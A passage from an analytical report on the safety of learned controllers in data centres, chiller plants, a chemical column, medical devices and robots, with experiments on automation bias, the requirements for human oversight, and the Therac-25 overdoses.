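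The operators prompted the change by asking whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. They had learned some better practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

Every five minutes, the controlling version reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the software chooses the combination that should use the least energy while meeting the safety constraints.

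Google built eight safeguards into the system. For example, the software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It checks the chosen action against constraints that the operators wrote, and the data centre's own control system then checks the action against a second set. Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and conventional rules then take over. Google also limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, even though this reduced the savings. A faulty thermometer could still let an unsafe action pass both checks if both relied on its reading.

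When the controlling version launched, the data centres used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before AI control. After nine months, the improvement was about 30%. Google attributes the gain to more data, but the AI's effect is hard to separate from the weather's because the comparison is with past performance. One operator praised the AI for learning to produce colder water in winter, when that takes less energy.

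The result of the reactor calculation depended mostly on how many hazardous recommendations an operator catches, and Google's experience could also help to estimate that number. But the 2018 account doesn't report how many recommendations operators rejected, or how many direct commands the local control system later refused. Without these figures, nobody outside Google can estimate how much protection the data centres lost when operators stopped approving each change.

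### Chiller trials in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) compared a learned controller, which made 288 decisions a day, with a conventional one from Trane, which provided the building management system. The trials took place on two chiller plants, which cool water for air conditioning. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

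The two controllers ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's decisions could still affect the results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. This is much fairer than comparing with past performance.

The learned controller used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at the university and 13% less at the other site. Trane's controller was a strong baseline because engineers had tuned it while preparing the buildings for the AI. In one trial, the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment ran near full capacity and the AI had less to optimise.

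For each decision, the software generated 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 limits on commands. It then had to predict whether each combination would break any of 24 limits on measurements, such as water temperatures. Several neural networks made each prediction, and the software kept a combination only if

μ + ασ ≤ u.

Here μ is the networks' average prediction, σ measures how much their predictions differ, u is the limit and α sets the margin for those differences. Suppose the average predicted water temperature is 44 °F, σ is 0.5 °F and α is 2. The combination passes if the limit is 45 °F or higher. The margin protects against uncertainty that shows up as differences between the predictions, but not against a mistake that all the networks make, which can happen because they learned from the same data.

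The software sometimes tried a combination to learn from it, favouring those for which the networks' predictions of energy use differed. It tried only combinations that met the limits. The building management system could change any command before it reached the equipment.

The measurements stayed within their limits most of the time, about as often as under Trane's controller. Both controllers broke some limits that turned out to be too tight. Writing the limits was difficult because the buildings' managers had never had to state them so precisely. They could recognise a problem when they saw it, but could not list every possible problem in advance. Some limits on commands conflicted, which left no permitted command until the researchers and managers found the conflict.

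The researchers also found a fault that ordinary accuracy tests had missed. Trane's controller had followed fixed rules, so the historical data contained many identical commands. A network trained on these data could predict energy use well from the weather and demand alone, and its predictions often did not depend on the commands at all. It would therefore have been useless for choosing between commands. To detect this fault, the researchers changed one setting at a time, for example by moving the chilled-water target by half a degree, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as an engineer would expect.

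Conditions changed during the trials. When only one chiller runs, the thermometer at its outlet and the one in the shared pipe should give nearly the same reading. But the readings drifted apart, and they jumped when someone recalibrated the outlet thermometers. Chillers also lose efficiency over months or years as dirt and minerals build up, then recover suddenly after cleaning. The AI learned to correct for some sensor errors, but three months is too short to test it against years of slow change.

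The AI also changed during the trials. It retrained every day on all the data so far, and the team fixed software faults and made several changes to the program that relayed its commands. That is reasonable when the aim is to save energy, but for estimating a failure rate, the trials in effect tested dozens of slightly different controllers for a day each.

The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats this evidence as two field experiments, not as proof of a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source, because the system might use predictive control instead. However, Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. Whether the two systems count as reinforcement learning makes little difference to a risk analysis, because both use trained networks to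 predict what each command will do, and a wrong prediction can make a bad command look like the best one.

### A distillation column in Japan

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. At a JSR chemical plant in Japan, operators had to adjust the valves of one column by hand, because rain or snow could upset it faster than conventional controllers could respond. A reinforcement learning system took over the valves for 35 days in a trial that Yokogawa (2022), a maker of plant control systems, describes as a world first.

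Unlike the greenhouse platform, this AI moved the valves directly, without a conventional controller. It had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level, separate two substances with similar boiling points, and use as much waste heat as possible.

Preparation took most of an 18-month project. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the AI learned to control the simulated column. They then checked the AI against past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. Next, the AI received live data, and experienced operators judged whether they were satisfied with its instructions. This stage resembled an advisory system and let the operators object before a mistake could affect the column.

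The plant kept its existing interlocks and had a plan for how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran the column for 840 hours. The products met their specifications and JSR shipped them. Staff monitored the column, and Yokogawa reports that "basically, no human intervention was required".

"Basically" leaves room for a few interventions. The announcement doesn't report how many there were, how often an interlock acted, or any figures for energy or yield. The trial had no comparison period under manual control. It shows that the AI could run this column through five weeks of winter, which earlier automatic control had not managed. It doesn't show whether the AI was safer than the operators, although Yokogawa lists fewer human errors among the benefits.

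The AI went on to control the column for almost a year, which also included summer heat, according to TimesTech's *Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI Officially Adopted*. ENEOS Materials, which by then owned the plant, officially adopted the AI in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). Yokogawa also offers versions that choose targets for a conventional controller or only propose them to operators. The year of direct control is weaker evidence for those versions, because it didn't test what operators would do with the proposals.

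More recent deployments, such as the home-heating trial and the greenhouse platform, mostly involve equipment that responds slowly and keep a conventional controller in the control loop. By 2026, learned controllers were in regular commercial use, but much of the public evidence about them came from single sites or from the companies selling the controllers.

### Insulin, anaesthesia and ventilation

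Medicine has stronger trial designs, which assign patients to treatments at random, but the best-known results are for conventional algorithms. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) gave 112 people a system that adjusted their insulin automatically. Another 56 used a pump and a glucose sensor without closed-loop control. Engineers had designed the control algorithm rather than training it on data.

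The share of time patients spent in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with automatic control and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Time with low glucose also fell slightly, so the improvement did not come from simply giving everyone more insulin.

Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. One person using the automatic system developed ketoacidosis after the insulin tubing failed. The STPA's leaking-tube scenario describes this kind of harm.

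Learned controllers have had much smaller trials. In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (2024), Kovatchev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a conventional insulin algorithm. Fifteen adults used both controllers in random order, each for 20 hours in a hotel. Their blood glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original algorithm, and neither caused a serious adverse event. The network needed about a sixth of the computing power, which is useful in a small device.

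A network trained to imitate an existing controller has a safety advantage over one that learns by trial and error, because engineers can compare it with the original on any input. Given identical inputs, the network and the original differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin an hour. A risk analysis would also need the largest difference and a search for the conditions that produce it, because an average can hide a rare large difference.

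*Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a learned system for managing glucose in hospital patients. In a trial with 16 patients under doctors' supervision, average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The trial had no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway. The result also reflects the work of both the model and the doctors, so it is weak evidence for letting the model control an insulin pump directly.

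In *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*, Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 90 older surgical patients to manual care or to conventional automatic controllers for anaesthesia, fluids and ventilation. A week later, the automatic group did slightly better on a test of thinking and memory. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) tested a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but they tested it on volunteers and compared its accuracy with published results from other studies. Volunteers don't have the blood loss, pain and other drugs that make anaesthesia difficult to control during surgery.

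### Robots run by language and vision models

The evidence is changing fastest for robots. General-purpose language models can now operate them, although they were not built to do so. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that success depended heavily on how engineers connected the model to the robot. Models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separately trained controller. A risk analysis therefore cannot apply results from one type of connection to another, even when the model and robot are the same.

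Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) tested models on ten household and light industrial tasks, using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes in playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. In every navigation attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

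An average across tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well the robot would do any one job. A factory that wanted it to fit parts would care about its perfect score on the conveyor, while a laundry would care about the task on which it scored zero.

Tests on real robots give similar results. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by the robotics company XDOF on two-armed robots. GPT-6.2 Astra completed an average of 41.2% of attempts across 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had completed 19.6%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

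The highest published success rate, 96%, comes from a much narrower job. Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision–language–action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a test of the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. One model followed the overall workflow and another controlled the arms and hands.

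This was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts it involved, how long it lasted or how fast the robot worked. If there were only 25 attempts, 96% would mean one failure, and the true success rate could easily be 85%, whereas 10,000 attempts would make the figure precise. The robot's reliability also depends on what counted as one attempt. If the 96% applied to each bracket, and brackets failed independently, the robot would fill a container of ten without error only 66% of the time.

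All of these figures go out of date quickly as the systems improve. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November 2026, after rising only from 17% to 25% in the year before. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Nine of the ten highest-ranked systems were less than three months old, so if a plant began a year-long trial of the best robot model, that model would probably be outdated by the end.

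### Why a success rate is not a rate of harm

A robot can injure someone while completing a task, or fail the task safely. The examples below are illustrative, except for the spill limit, which comes from Artificial Analysis' coffee task.

| What the robot does | Result for the task | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the laundry on the chair | Failure | None |
| Drops a heavy part on the way to the container | Failure | A crushed foot |
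| Pours the water through the coffee filter and spills 4% (the limit is 5%) | Success | A scald, if someone's hand is nearby |
| Places a bracket correctly after striking a worker's arm | Success | A broken arm |

A buyer who compares two robots only by success rate may choose the more dangerous one. Suppose one robot completes 96% of its picks and strikes a person once in 100,000 picks. Another completes only 60% because it stops whenever it is unsure, but it strikes a person once in a million picks. At 1,000 picks a day, the first would strike someone about every 100 days and the second about every three years.

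Better performance reduces some hazards, because a robot that grips reliably drops fewer loads. But it also changes how people use the robot. Managers are unlikely to put a robot that fails most of its tasks beside workers. Once the success rate reaches 96%, they may give it heavier parts and longer shifts and move people closer to it, so the number of injuries could rise even as the risk per pick falls.

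Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for incomplete tasks, so GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score was 71 out of 100 although it completed 61 attempts. Partial credit is sensible for measuring progress, but a half-finished task can be more dangerous than one the robot never started, for example if the robot stops while holding a full kettle over someone's lap.

Some tests come closer to measuring harm. XDOF's staff label collisions and failed grasps separately from task success, and Artificial Analysis' navigation task required the robot to leave a package undisturbed. In 2025, the safety firm Andon Labs tested language models on a small wheeled robot, and DIGITIMES reports that the robot misjudged the terrain and fell down stairs. A fall is more useful to a risk analyst than a failed delivery because it identifies a hazard that a guard rail or a separate drop sensor could control. Tests of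 whether a robot refuses malicious instructions measure a different risk, since most accidents don't involve an attacker.

Gao and colleagues treat safety, robustness, efficiency and autonomy as separate measures and point out that these can conflict. Human interventions may fall because the robot went without help it needed, rather than because it improved.

A useful trial report would give the number of collisions, dropped loads, excessive forces and human interventions per hour, along with how close people were. A short trial still could not measure the rate of rare injuries. XDOF can run 480 attempts a day, so by the 3/n rule, a day without an injury would support only the claim that injuries happen in fewer than 1 in 160 attempts. Collisions and near misses are frequent enough to measure in a short trial, but analysts then have to estimate how many would have hurt someone.

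### Controllers tested inside other protection

In their industrial trials, Google, Trane and JSR kept the AI within set limits, left conventional control or interlocks in place, and allowed people to take over. The trials would have been reckless without these precautions, but the precautions make it difficult to tell how safe the AI itself was.

If an AI sends ten hazardous commands in a year and the automatic trip guarding against them fails 1 time in 100, the chance of a year without an accident is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A controller that sent no hazardous commands would have almost the same accident record. An accident-free year is therefore good evidence that the AI and the trip are safe together, but almost no evidence that the AI would be safe without the trip.

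The trials were short, even as tests of the whole arrangement. The next table applies the 3/n rule to each trial, as if no dangerous failure had occurred.

| Trial | Time under automatic control | Highest rate of dangerous failures that a clean record would leave plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers, both sites together | About 2,160 hours | One a month |
| Distillation column, first run | 840 hours | One every 12 days |
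| Distillation column, whole test | Almost a year | One every four months |
| Neural-network insulin controller | 300 hours | One every four days |
| Conventional insulin controller | About 56 patient-years | One every 19 patient-years |

Supporting even SIL 1 for a continuous function would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years on one column. The true failure rates may be far lower than those in the table, but the trials are too short to show it. The hours on a single column are also hardly independent, which weakens the evidence.

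Plants could learn much more from the same trials by counting how often the protection stopped a hazardous command. If the trip stopped ten in a year, engineers could estimate the true rate of hazardous commands at between about 5 and 18 a year, and then calculate how reliable the trip has to be. They should review each case by hand to exclude false rejections.

Engineers can also test an AI without its protection where nobody can get hurt. They can run it on a simulator, or let it propose commands for a real plant that another controller is running, as in the preparation for the Yokogawa trial. They can also deliberately add faults on a test bench, such as a thermometer that reads 2 °C low. However, a simulator contains only the faults its builders thought of. When the AI only proposes commands, engineers can't see how the plant would have responded to them, or what the AI would have done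 next.

A good record also stops applying when the limits change. Google planned to widen the range of settings its cooling AI could use as the technology matured, to save more energy. The AI would have no operating record in the new part of the range, and its networks would have less data for their predictions there. A plant that widens its limits should treat the change as a new trial, with closer monitoring, and should be able to return to the old limits.

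Slow drift is difficult to test because the equipment, the sensors and the AI all change together. At the chiller plants, recalibrating a thermometer could make the recent training data misleading. An AI that retrains every day may adapt within weeks, but it may also learn from a faulty sensor and treat its readings as normal. A plant could check for this by occasionally returning control to the conventional system for a day, as the researchers did throughout the chiller trials, and comparing the results. Few operators would want to give up the savings, but they would lose only about 3% of them by doing this one day a month.

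The operators are part of the trial too. JSR's operators had run the column by hand for years, and they had helped to assess the new system they were watching. After several years of automatic control, some of them will have retired, and their successors may never have adjusted the valves themselves. An operator who then has to take over during a snowstorm will have less practice than anyone who took part in the trial.

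## Experiments on people who supervise automated equipment

A person who supervises an AI system protects others only by noticing its mistakes and correcting them in time. Researchers have measured how often people do this when reading advice and when watching equipment that acts by itself.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch did this with 56 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. Three groups had software that diagnosed each fault, and a fourth worked without it.

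While the software's diagnoses were correct, assisted students ordered the right repair almost every time, and unassisted students did so about 91% of the time. Then the software gave one wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 assisted students (43%) followed it. 13 of the 14 unassisted students identified the same fault correctly. If operators missed 43% of hazardous recommendations, removing the operators would raise the reactor's risk estimate by a factor of 2.3 instead of ten.

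Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation just after the decision and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed a wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening all the necessary readings. Four of those five could not report the readings correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, although the display had shown a much lower one. A log showing that an operator opened the right screens is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked the readings.

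Doctors make similar mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors, each with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

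The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given error-free AI suggestions and 76.1% in the group given some suggestions with planted errors. If both groups did equally well when the suggestions were error-free, the second group was right in only about 62% of cases with flawed suggestions. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong advice lowered accuracy below its unaided level.

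The largest effect comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| People and task | Right with correct advice | Right with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
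| Engineering students, faults in a simulated process | Almost 100% | 57% |
| Doctors, written cases | 90.5% | About 62% (estimated) |
| Least experienced radiologists, mammograms | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Most experienced radiologists, mammograms | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The results probably differ partly because some advice is harder to check. A few readings could show what was wrong with the life-support system, but a mammogram often leaves room for judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. An operator who has to decode a list of joint torques before objecting to it will probably object less often than one who reads a temperature.

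Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. Experts doing tasks from their own jobs showed much weaker bias or none. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so a plant should test its own operators before assuming that experience protects them from this bias.

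### Watching equipment that acts by itself

People who supervise a system that controls equipment directly face a further difficulty, because no recommendation prompts them to check it. People notice more failures when automation fails often, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which they still noticed fewer than people doing the same task by hand. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a study of 16 volunteers at a French aerospace laboratory, reports that their minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was, so making automation less reliable does not solve inattention.

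*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared two degrees of automation on the same simulated air traffic task. For 102 students, software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students decided whether to act. For another 102, the software prevented collisions itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

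The students who supervised the automatic version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but the number they resolved did not differ significantly. A 12-second delay could use up all the time available to stop a robot.

Students in both groups did worse when their workload rose. For each point above a student's own average on a ten-point workload scale, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. An operator is therefore most likely to miss an AI's mistake when workload is high because the plant already has other problems.

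The life-support experiment also compared degrees of automation. One version of the software only diagnosed the fault, a second also recommended actions, and a third carried out the whole repair once the student approved. Between 36% and 50% of each group followed the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the versions. But students who used the third version did fewer of the necessary checks on the most complicated faults.

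Students who used the third version also lost some manual control skill. When all the students had to work without the software after two hours, those who had carried out the repairs themselves kept the oxygen level in range better than at the start, while those who had used the third version did slightly worse. Their ability to diagnose faults did not decline. Two hours is far too short to show what happens to operators after several years, and Manzey and colleagues warn that the real loss may be greater.

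In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a wider pattern across 18 experiments. More automation improved routine work and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. They also had poorer situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what the equipment was doing and what it was likely to do next. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

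Most of those experiments did not use professional operators in realistic settings. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning had re-examined a study in which unfamiliar automation took a simulated reactor from cold to half power, and reported that the expected loss of performance did not appear there either.

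Wickens and colleagues object that the failures in the 2020 study were in the plant's valves, while the software that helped the crews kept working. The awareness test covered which readings were important, not their current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real effect. The objection about the valves matters most for a risk analysis of an AI controller, because the crews never had to notice a fault in the automation itself. The result suggests that automation need not stop trained crews from handling a stuck valve.

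### When a person counts as a protection layer

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight: understanding the system, the self-control to act on one's judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. It also lists too little reaction time as a way oversight fails. Analysts can turn these points into practical requirements for equipment and apply them both to a process that becomes dangerous 20 seconds after a wrong command and to one that takes two hours to do so. A legal duty to provide human oversight does not by itself satisfy any of these requirements.

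| Requirement | Dangerous in 20 seconds | Dangerous in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Information independent of the model | An immediate alarm from a separate sensor | A separate thermometer that the operator reads every half-hour |
| Enough time | Too little to diagnose a fault, perhaps enough to press a button | Enough, if the operator notices early |
| Means to intervene | A stop button within reach that the AI cannot override | A manual valve, even if it is ten minutes' walk away |
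| Training | One response, practised until it is automatic | Practice in diagnosis and manual control |

In the life-support experiment, students took an average of 21 to 28 seconds from the alarm to ordering the repair, even when the software displayed the correct diagnosis. The repair then took another 60 seconds. A faster operator might press a stop button within 20 seconds, but a separate sensor that can sound an alarm can also stop the equipment without waiting for a person. Analysts should therefore give the operator no credit in the fast process and require an automatic trip.

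In the slow process, the operator might wait 30 minutes for the next reading, spend 10 minutes on diagnosis and walk 10 minutes to the valve. If the reactor then needs 40 minutes to cool, the response takes 90 minutes and leaves 30 minutes to spare. But the two hours start with the wrong command, not the alarm, so an alarm that sounds after 100 minutes leaves only 20 minutes, which is not enough.

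Two hours to intervene also don't help if the operator relies on the same thermometer that misled the model, or if the AI can reopen the valve. Authority to intervene doesn't help an operator who can't recognize a wrong command. Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that supervisors usually do not know the range of decisions an AI can make or the ways it can malfunction. Training for the slow process should therefore include examples of the model's errors as well as of broken pumps and valves.

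### Designs that help people catch errors

Practice with failures has the clearest support. In the second life-support experiment, 44 of the 88 students saw the software give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of these, 2 followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the software fail before. With a miss rate of 2 in 44, the operator would reduce the reactor's estimated risk by a factor of 22.

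The researchers had warned all the students that the software could be wrong, so seeing it fail had an effect beyond that of the warning. Trust recovered slowly as the software gave further correct diagnoses, but the students who had seen it fail kept checking thoroughly for the full two hours. A plant could provide the same experience by adding wrong AI commands to simulator exercises. Warnings may still have some value. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that they reduced the bias that students picked up from an AI in a simulated medical task.

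Intervention points can give people a reason to check. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which software acted unless the operator vetoed the action within a fixed time. These operators spent longer checking than operators whose software only advised them, and they coped better after a complete failure. They gained nothing by approving quickly, because the wait was the same whatever they did. Differences in time pressure and practice make the result hard to interpret. A fixed wait would also be useless in the 20-second process.

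Doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. For a slow process, the display could require the operator to enter a setpoint before showing the model's.

The evidence on readable summaries is mixed. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors, in which three of six suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1 contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw the AI's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other language models, so the benefit may come from the second opinion rather than the colours.

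An explanation from the AI itself is less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that, in the nuclear simulator, displays showing what the automation was doing helped with individual components but not when the automation carried out whole procedures. An AI that runs an entire process is closer to the second case.

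Arithmetic supports alarms with few false positives more strongly than these experiments do. If a hazardous command occurs every 100 days and the alarm also sounds falsely once a day, only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. In the air traffic experiment, the highlighting software marked harmless pairs of aircraft along with real conflicts, and the students who used it intervened needlessly more often. But they also reacted faster to the conflicts that the software missed, perhaps because they were still judging each pair themselves. A design that removes every false alarm by letting the software decide may lose that advantage.

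### When human intervention adds errors

The argument against human review is that people can replace correct outputs with wrong ones. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 1,300 assessments in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. With the AI's support, they corrected 384 errors but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. When clinicians rejected the AI's recommendation, their final answer was right in only 33 of 104 cases.

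Automation bias explains few of the 46 new errors. In 33 of them, the clinician changed a correct first diagnosis that the AI had agreed with.

An AI can also do better alone than a person using it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

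A reviewer's usefulness depends on how often the AI is wrong and what the reviewer can do. Suppose an AI sends 10,000 commands and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches nine of them but wrongly changes 1% of the correct ones adds about 100 errors. If the reviewer can only stop the equipment, the same mistakes cause about 100 needless stops, which reduce production but may hurt nobody. Letting a reviewer stop the equipment is therefore easier to justify than letting them enter a new setpoint, provided that the equipment has a safe state.

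Written cases favour the AI, because someone has already collected the relevant facts. An operator in a plant can smell a leak or remember that a colleague moved a clamp, but the model may not have this information.

### How far the results apply to real plants

The experiments lasted hours, and failures were common. The air traffic software missed one conflict in five, and half of the suggestions in the trials with planted errors were wrong. A plant's AI might send a hazardous command once a year, and an operator who has watched it work correctly on every previous shift may be less alert than any volunteer. But the operator also knows the equipment and has more to lose than a student in a simulation.

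Some findings also fail to replicate. Griffiths and colleagues had previously found that more trust in the automation slowed students' reactions to its failures. In a new experiment, they did not find this effect again under the same degree of automation. Across both groups, students resolved more of the conflicts that the automation missed when their trust was above their own average. A plant should therefore not copy a miss rate from a published experiment into its risk analysis. It could measure its own by adding unannounced wrong commands to routine simulator sessions, but it would need 59 detections in a row to support a miss rate below 5%, and operators who know about the tests will be watching for them.

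## What accident investigations and incident records show

Accident records cover years of ordinary use and include faults that nobody thought to test, whereas trials and experiments last for hours or months and researchers choose most of the faults in advance. Two of the most instructive accidents involved radiotherapy machines that used ordinary software, not AI, and ran with settings that nobody had read.

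### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had installed only 11. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine produced a beam of electrons and could treat patients with it directly or convert it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam over an area wide enough to be safe. In X-ray mode, the beam hit a metal target, and the resulting X-rays passed through a filter. The filter absorbed so much radiation that the electron beam had to be about 100 times stronger than in electron mode. The main danger was that the machine would fire a beam of that strength with the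 turntable in the wrong position.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that guarded against this. AECL did not duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the patient needed electrons, and corrected the entry. She was experienced and finished within eight seconds, while the software was still setting the machine's magnets. One part of the software read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, but the part that set the beam missed it and kept the X-ray settings. The software did not check whether the turntable position matched the beam settings.

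The screen showed that the beam was ready. When the operator turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain. It also reported 6 units of radiation instead of the 202 she had requested, because the beam had overwhelmed the detectors. She pressed a single key to continue, as operators normally did when the machine paused.

The patient had felt a jolt and was getting up when the second beam hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because someone had unplugged the video monitor and the audio monitor did not work. The prescription was for 1.8 gray, a normal dose for one session. Later simulations put the dose he received at 165 to 250 gray, and he died five months after the accident.

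The operator had little reason to suspect an overdose. The machine often stopped, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator's instructors had also told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

| Accident | What staff saw | Estimated dose (gray) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | A patient who said the machine had burned her | 150–200, once or twice | Unknown |
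| Hamilton, July 1985 | "No dose", after each of five attempts | 130–170 | Probably software; AECL suspected a switch |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Striped reddening of the skin | Lower than in 1987 | Unknown |
| Tyler, March 1986 | "Malfunction 54" and a low dose reading | 165–250 | Correction missed during fast typing |
| Tyler, April 1986 | "Malfunction 54" and a loud noise | About 250 in AECL's later test | Same as in March |
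| Yakima, January 1987 | No dose reading, then "flatness" | 80–100 | Software skipped the turntable check |

### Why the overdoses continued

AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, redesigned the switch system, and told hospitals that the change had cut the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn three months later, the staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that figure. AECL also told them that it knew of no similar injuries.

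AECL's 1983 fault tree for the Therac-25 left out programming errors and gave a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ that the computer would select the wrong mode, without justifying the number. If that was an hourly rate and all 11 machines had run day and night for four years, the expected number of wrong-mode events would be about 0.0015, whereas the machine in Tyler had two in three weeks.

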